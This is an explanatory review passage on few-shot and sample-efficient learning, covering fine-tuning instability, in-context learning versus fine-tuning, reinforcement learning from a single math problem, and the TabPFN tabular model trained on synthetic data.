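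The missing correction makes Adam's early steps too large. With Adam's usual settings, the first step is about three times the learning rate. If the gradient stays the same, the steps grow to more than six times the learning rate by about the tenth step. Image models fine-tuned with too high a learning rate fail in a similar way.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. In the failed runs, the gradients shrank almost to zero early in training, so the model never fitted even its training examples and therefore had not overfitted. Small datasets mattered mainly because they led to fewer training steps.

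### Facts learned from context and from fine-tuning

Even when fine-tuning works, a model can learn a fact too narrowly. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared how far Gemini 1.5 Flash generalizes from facts in its prompt and from facts learned through fine-tuning. They used invented names and nonsense words so that the pretraining data could not contain the answers. For in-context learning, they put the whole training set in the prompt, or an eighth of the documents for the largest datasets. They compared the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers.

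| Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 examples describing invented celebrities | Name the celebrity from the description, after training with the name first | In context nearly perfect, fine-tuned near zero |
| 100 comparisons between nonsense things, each in 10 examples | Reverse the comparison | In context better, by a smaller margin |
| 69 examples, each with two linked statements | Draw the logical conclusion | In context much better, fine-tuned somewhat above chance |
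| 2,200 short articles about 110 renamed categories | Reversals and deductions | In context moderately better |

The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing on the celebrity questions. Each question had one correct name and three wrong ones, so a random choice would be right a quarter of the time. In the training data, some other celebrities' names came after their descriptions, and the model gave those names the highest probability on every question. It had learned which names tend to end a sentence, much as a bird classifier can learn to associate kingfishers with water.

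Fine-tuning did better when the facts were connected to one another. In the articles about categories, the fine-tuned model could reverse some statements, perhaps because other sentences gave indirect support. For example, if an article says that eagles have wings, it is easier to work out that eagles are birds. In-context learning, where the data goes in the prompt, helped very little when training gave only a category's parent and the test asked for everything that followed from it.

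The gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning can nearly close if the model first writes out what the facts imply. Lampinen and colleagues gave a language model the training data as context, asked it for rephrasings, reversals and deductions, and added the results to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched or beat in-context learning in many of the tests. This is a form of data augmentation that uses logical consequences where image augmentation uses mirror images, and it adds no new facts.

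Most of these datasets are much larger than a few-shot task, and the experiments cover one model and one learning rate. The learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since other researchers have found that several models fail to reverse facts. In a preliminary test that used a made-up mathematical procedure instead of facts, in-context learning also did better, especially with few examples.

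### How fine-tuning can weaken in-context learning

Fine-tuning on one task can also make a model worse at learning other tasks from its prompt. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, worked out why in a simplified transformer with linear attention, whose best weights they could calculate exactly.

In this setup, each task is a list of *d* hidden weights θ. An input *x* has *d* numbers, and its label is θ·*x* plus noise of variance σ². The model is pretrained on many random tasks, each with a prompt of solved examples. It predicts the label of a new input from an average of the example labels, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. Like a prototype, this average is noisy when there are few examples.

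With few enough examples, the noise does more harm than the examples do good. For independent inputs of variance 1 and a task list of length 1, the examples help only if their number *n* satisfies

$$n \ge d(1 + \sigma^2) - 1$$

With *d* = 5 and σ² = 0.1, a model pretrained only on long prompts has a larger error with one to four examples in the prompt than with none. Lee and colleagues note that training on short prompts as well might remove this effect.

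They then fine-tuned the model to answer one target task with no examples. Attention uses query and key matrices to match the new input with the examples, and a value matrix to set what information the matched examples pass on. The table gives the average squared error that follows from their formulas for *d* = 5 and σ² = 0.1. The lowest possible error is 0.1. In the opposite task, every hidden weight has the reverse sign.

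| Training | Target task, no examples | Target task, many examples | Opposite task, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tune all weights, no examples in prompts | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Fine-tune value matrix only, no examples in prompts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tune value matrix, with and without examples | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Fine-tuning every weight stores the target task in the model, which then stops matching the new input with the examples in the prompt. The examples only weaken the stored answer, so adding them increases the error even on the target task. This resembles the memorization problem in meta-learning, where a network ignores its support set. Freezing the query and key matrices preserves the matching but reduces accuracy somewhat when the prompt has no examples.

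The last row shows the effect of also training on prompts with examples from the target task. The error on that task falls to the minimum, but the error on the opposite task rises from 0.11 to 0.15. The model has adjusted how much weight it gives to its examples to suit the target task, and this adjustment fits other tasks worse the further they are from the target.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They fine-tuned the model on humanities questions. Updating all the weights improved accuracy on prompts without examples but lowered it on prompts with seven examples. Updating only the value matrices preserved the seven-example accuracy. Adding prompts with examples to the training raised seven-example accuracy in the humanities but lowered it in science and mathematics. The model had probably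 already been instruction-tuned, so this test supports the theory's general pattern rather than its exact predictions.

### Learning from a single problem

Reinforcement learning can improve a language model a great deal with one training problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on one problem about wind pressure on a sail. At every step the model wrote 1,024 solutions. A program gave each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if wrong, and training made the rewarded solutions more likely.

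The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | MATH500 | Six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| The sail problem with a solution in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| Sail problem, reward for answer format only | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Sail problem, reward for the right answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| 1,209 problems, reward for the right answer | 73.6% | 35.9% |

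Training on the single problem was almost as good as training on 1,209. Training on a geometry problem instead of the sail problem worked slightly better, with 73.6% and 35.7%. Accuracy on the sail problem reached nearly 100% before step 100, but average test accuracy rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. After about 1,400 steps the model overfit. Its solutions to the sail problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, but its solutions to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

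Much of the improvement comes from fixing how the model presents its answers. The untrained model often failed to give a final answer in the required form, and about 40% of its MATH500 solutions ended in repetition. In the third row, training rewarded any solution in which the program could find an answer, even a wrong one. This reward alone produced about four fifths of the MATH500 gain and two thirds of the average gain. Wang and colleagues trained on each of 14 problems separately, and nearly all of them raised MATH500 accuracy by 28 points or more, which is about the gain from the format reward.

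Wang and colleagues argue that the remaining gain comes from reasoning ability the base model already has, which one problem is enough to bring out. Before this training, the model could do every step of the sail problem, though it often got the final cube root wrong, so the problem taught it hardly any mathematics. The model also learns from its own attempts, about 1.4 million by step 1,400, rather than from one fixed solution as in ordinary fine-tuning.

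They also suggest that the single problem acts as a check on the model's approaches. The training loss includes a term that favors varied output, so the model keeps trying new approaches and making occasional mistakes that training can correct. The reward then discourages any approach that no longer gives the known answer. They have not proved this, but an experiment with wrong labels fits it. The official answer to the sail problem is 12.8, though 12.7 is more accurate, and training with these labels gave MATH500 scores of 74.8% and 73.4%, respectively. Wrong labels did more harm when the model could learn to produce them. Labeling the answer 4, which the model can learn to produce, gave 57.0%, while an absurd six-digit label that the model never produced gave 64.4%, close to the format-only result.

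The result depended on far more than one example by the rule of Perez and colleagues, who count every label that influenced a decision. To find good problems, Wang and colleagues first trained on all 1,209 and ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied. They also reported results from the training step with the best average score on the test benchmarks. However, problems near the bottom of the ranking also worked well, which makes the ranking less important.

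The size of the gain depends on the model. On a 7-billion-weight version of the same model, training on one problem raised the six-benchmark average from 22.4% to 40.2%. Putting the sail problem in the prompt instead, without changing any weights, raised it to 37.4%. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average rose from 17.5% to only 19.0% with one problem and 19.8% with the full set. All the training problems came from mathematics, and no model had more than 7 billion weights.

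*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the result to other subjects. Training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked better than any natural one. This fits the idea that the training brings out skills the model already has, since the model couldn't have learned biology from a mathematics problem.

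### How TabPFN learns from synthetic tables

Data scientists usually handle tables with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. These methods start afresh on every table. TabPFN is a transformer that Hollmann and colleagues trained once, on about 100 million synthetic datasets, which they made as follows:

1. Draw the number of rows and columns and the difficulty at random.
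2. Draw a random graph of causes and effects.
3. For each row, feed random noise into the start of the graph and pass it along the links. Each link applies a random function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts values into categories, and adds noise.
4. Pick some points in the graph as columns and one as the label.
5. Distort some columns, round others, and remove some values, as happens in real tables.
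6. Hide the labels of some rows and train the transformer to predict them from the rest of the table.

Training TabPFN took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. To use it on a real table, a researcher gives it the labeled and unlabeled rows together, and it predicts the missing labels in a single pass without changing its weights.

Each synthetic table works like an episode in episodic training. Unlike image classification tasks, the tables can't be merged into one large classification problem, because the same columns may predict opposite labels in two tables. The network also can't memorize an answer that holds for all tables, so it has to use each table's labeled rows.

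An example shows why such training discourages overfitting. Suppose every synthetic table has two yes-or-no columns. The label copies column A in half the tables and column B in the other half, with a 10% chance of error in each row. A new table has two labeled rows, and column A matches the label in both while column B matches it in one. The probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if A is the source and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if B is, so the probability that A is the source is 0.9.

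For a new row with A = yes and B = no, the probability of the label "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A network trained on many such tables gets its lowest loss by predicting 0.82, while a rule fitted to the two rows alone could predict "yes" with near certainty. TabPFN approximates this kind of calculation, called Bayesian prediction, over a far larger range of tables. The one-shot method of Li, Fergus and Perona was also Bayesian.

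*TabPFN* (2025), a paper for statisticians, reports that the TabPFN model can sometimes beat LASSO, a standard method for linear problems in which few columns matter, even when LASSO's assumptions hold.

### Results against tuned trees

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns, using 90% of each dataset for training. The table compares TabPFN with CatBoost, the strongest tree method with default settings. Scores are scaled so that the worst method on each dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1, which exaggerates small differences.

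| Test | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

The default TabPFN took 2.8 seconds per classification dataset on average and beat every other method, even when the others were tuned for four hours. With half the training rows, it matched the default CatBoost trained on all of them. Useless columns hurt it no more than they hurt the other methods, whereas useless features ruined the prototype classifier in the earlier Gaussian example. TabPFN's main practical drawback was slow prediction. With 10,000 rows and 10 columns, it took 0.2 seconds to predict one new row, compared with 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost.

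The limits come from the synthetic data. Hollmann and colleagues recommend other methods for larger tables and for regression problems with very abrupt changes. TabPFN-2.5, a later version, handled rapid oscillations badly, and the next version handled them better after its developers added more of them to the synthetic data. An image network has the same problem when its base classes include nothing like the target. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) improved the second version's results on 29 small datasets by continuing its pretraining on real data.

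Progress has been quick. *TabPFN-3* (2026), from Prior Labs, the company behind the model, describes a version that handles a million rows with 200 columns, or 1,000 rows with 20,000 columns. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, this version beat tuned and combined versions of the three main tree methods in over 80% of comparisons, and it beat AutoGluon, which combines many models and tunes them for four hours, in 56%. Google's TabFM also learned only from synthetic tables, hundreds of millions of them (Kong and Das, *Introducing TabFM*, 2026). *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) already uses TabPFN-3.5.

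The advantage doesn't hold everywhere. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that older methods did as well as these models on medical data. The models' developers also ran many of the favorable comparisons themselves, though TabArena is a public benchmark that outside groups maintain.

### Tables with only a few labeled rows

Most of these tests use hundreds or thousands of labeled rows. With only a few, TabPFN's accuracy depends heavily on the number. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, the second version of TabPFN scored 52.3 out of 100 with four labeled rows, 57.3 with 16, 69.3 with 64, and 76.4 with as many as would fit. A model can learn from synthetic tables how to learn from rows, but not which of several plausible rules holds in a new table.

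A language model can use knowledge that TabPFN doesn't have, because it can read the column names. If a table has columns for age, blood pressure and smoking, a language model can make a reasonable guess about heart disease without any labeled rows. *Do You Even Need More Data* (2026) tested this on 32 datasets, scoring each method by how well it ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.722 with no labeled rows, and TabPFN-3 Plus, a commercial version of TabPFN, scored 0.732 with 16. The column names and general knowledge were therefore worth nearly 16 labeled rows, whereas a class name was worth about one photograph for image models.

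Some of that knowledge may be memory of the datasets themselves, since well-known tables appear in the text that language models train on. GPT-4o-mini trailed TabPFN-3 Plus by 0.005 on the 24 established datasets and by 0.029 on eight datasets published after the language models' training data ended. The wider gap is weak evidence of memorization, because the new datasets were few and were harder for both methods. Smaller language models did worse, with Qwen3-1.7B at 0.605.

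The advantage of reading column names shrinks as the number of labeled examples grows. *TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces another model trained on synthetic tables, describes language models adapted to tables as promising but weaker than models built for tables once there is enough training data.
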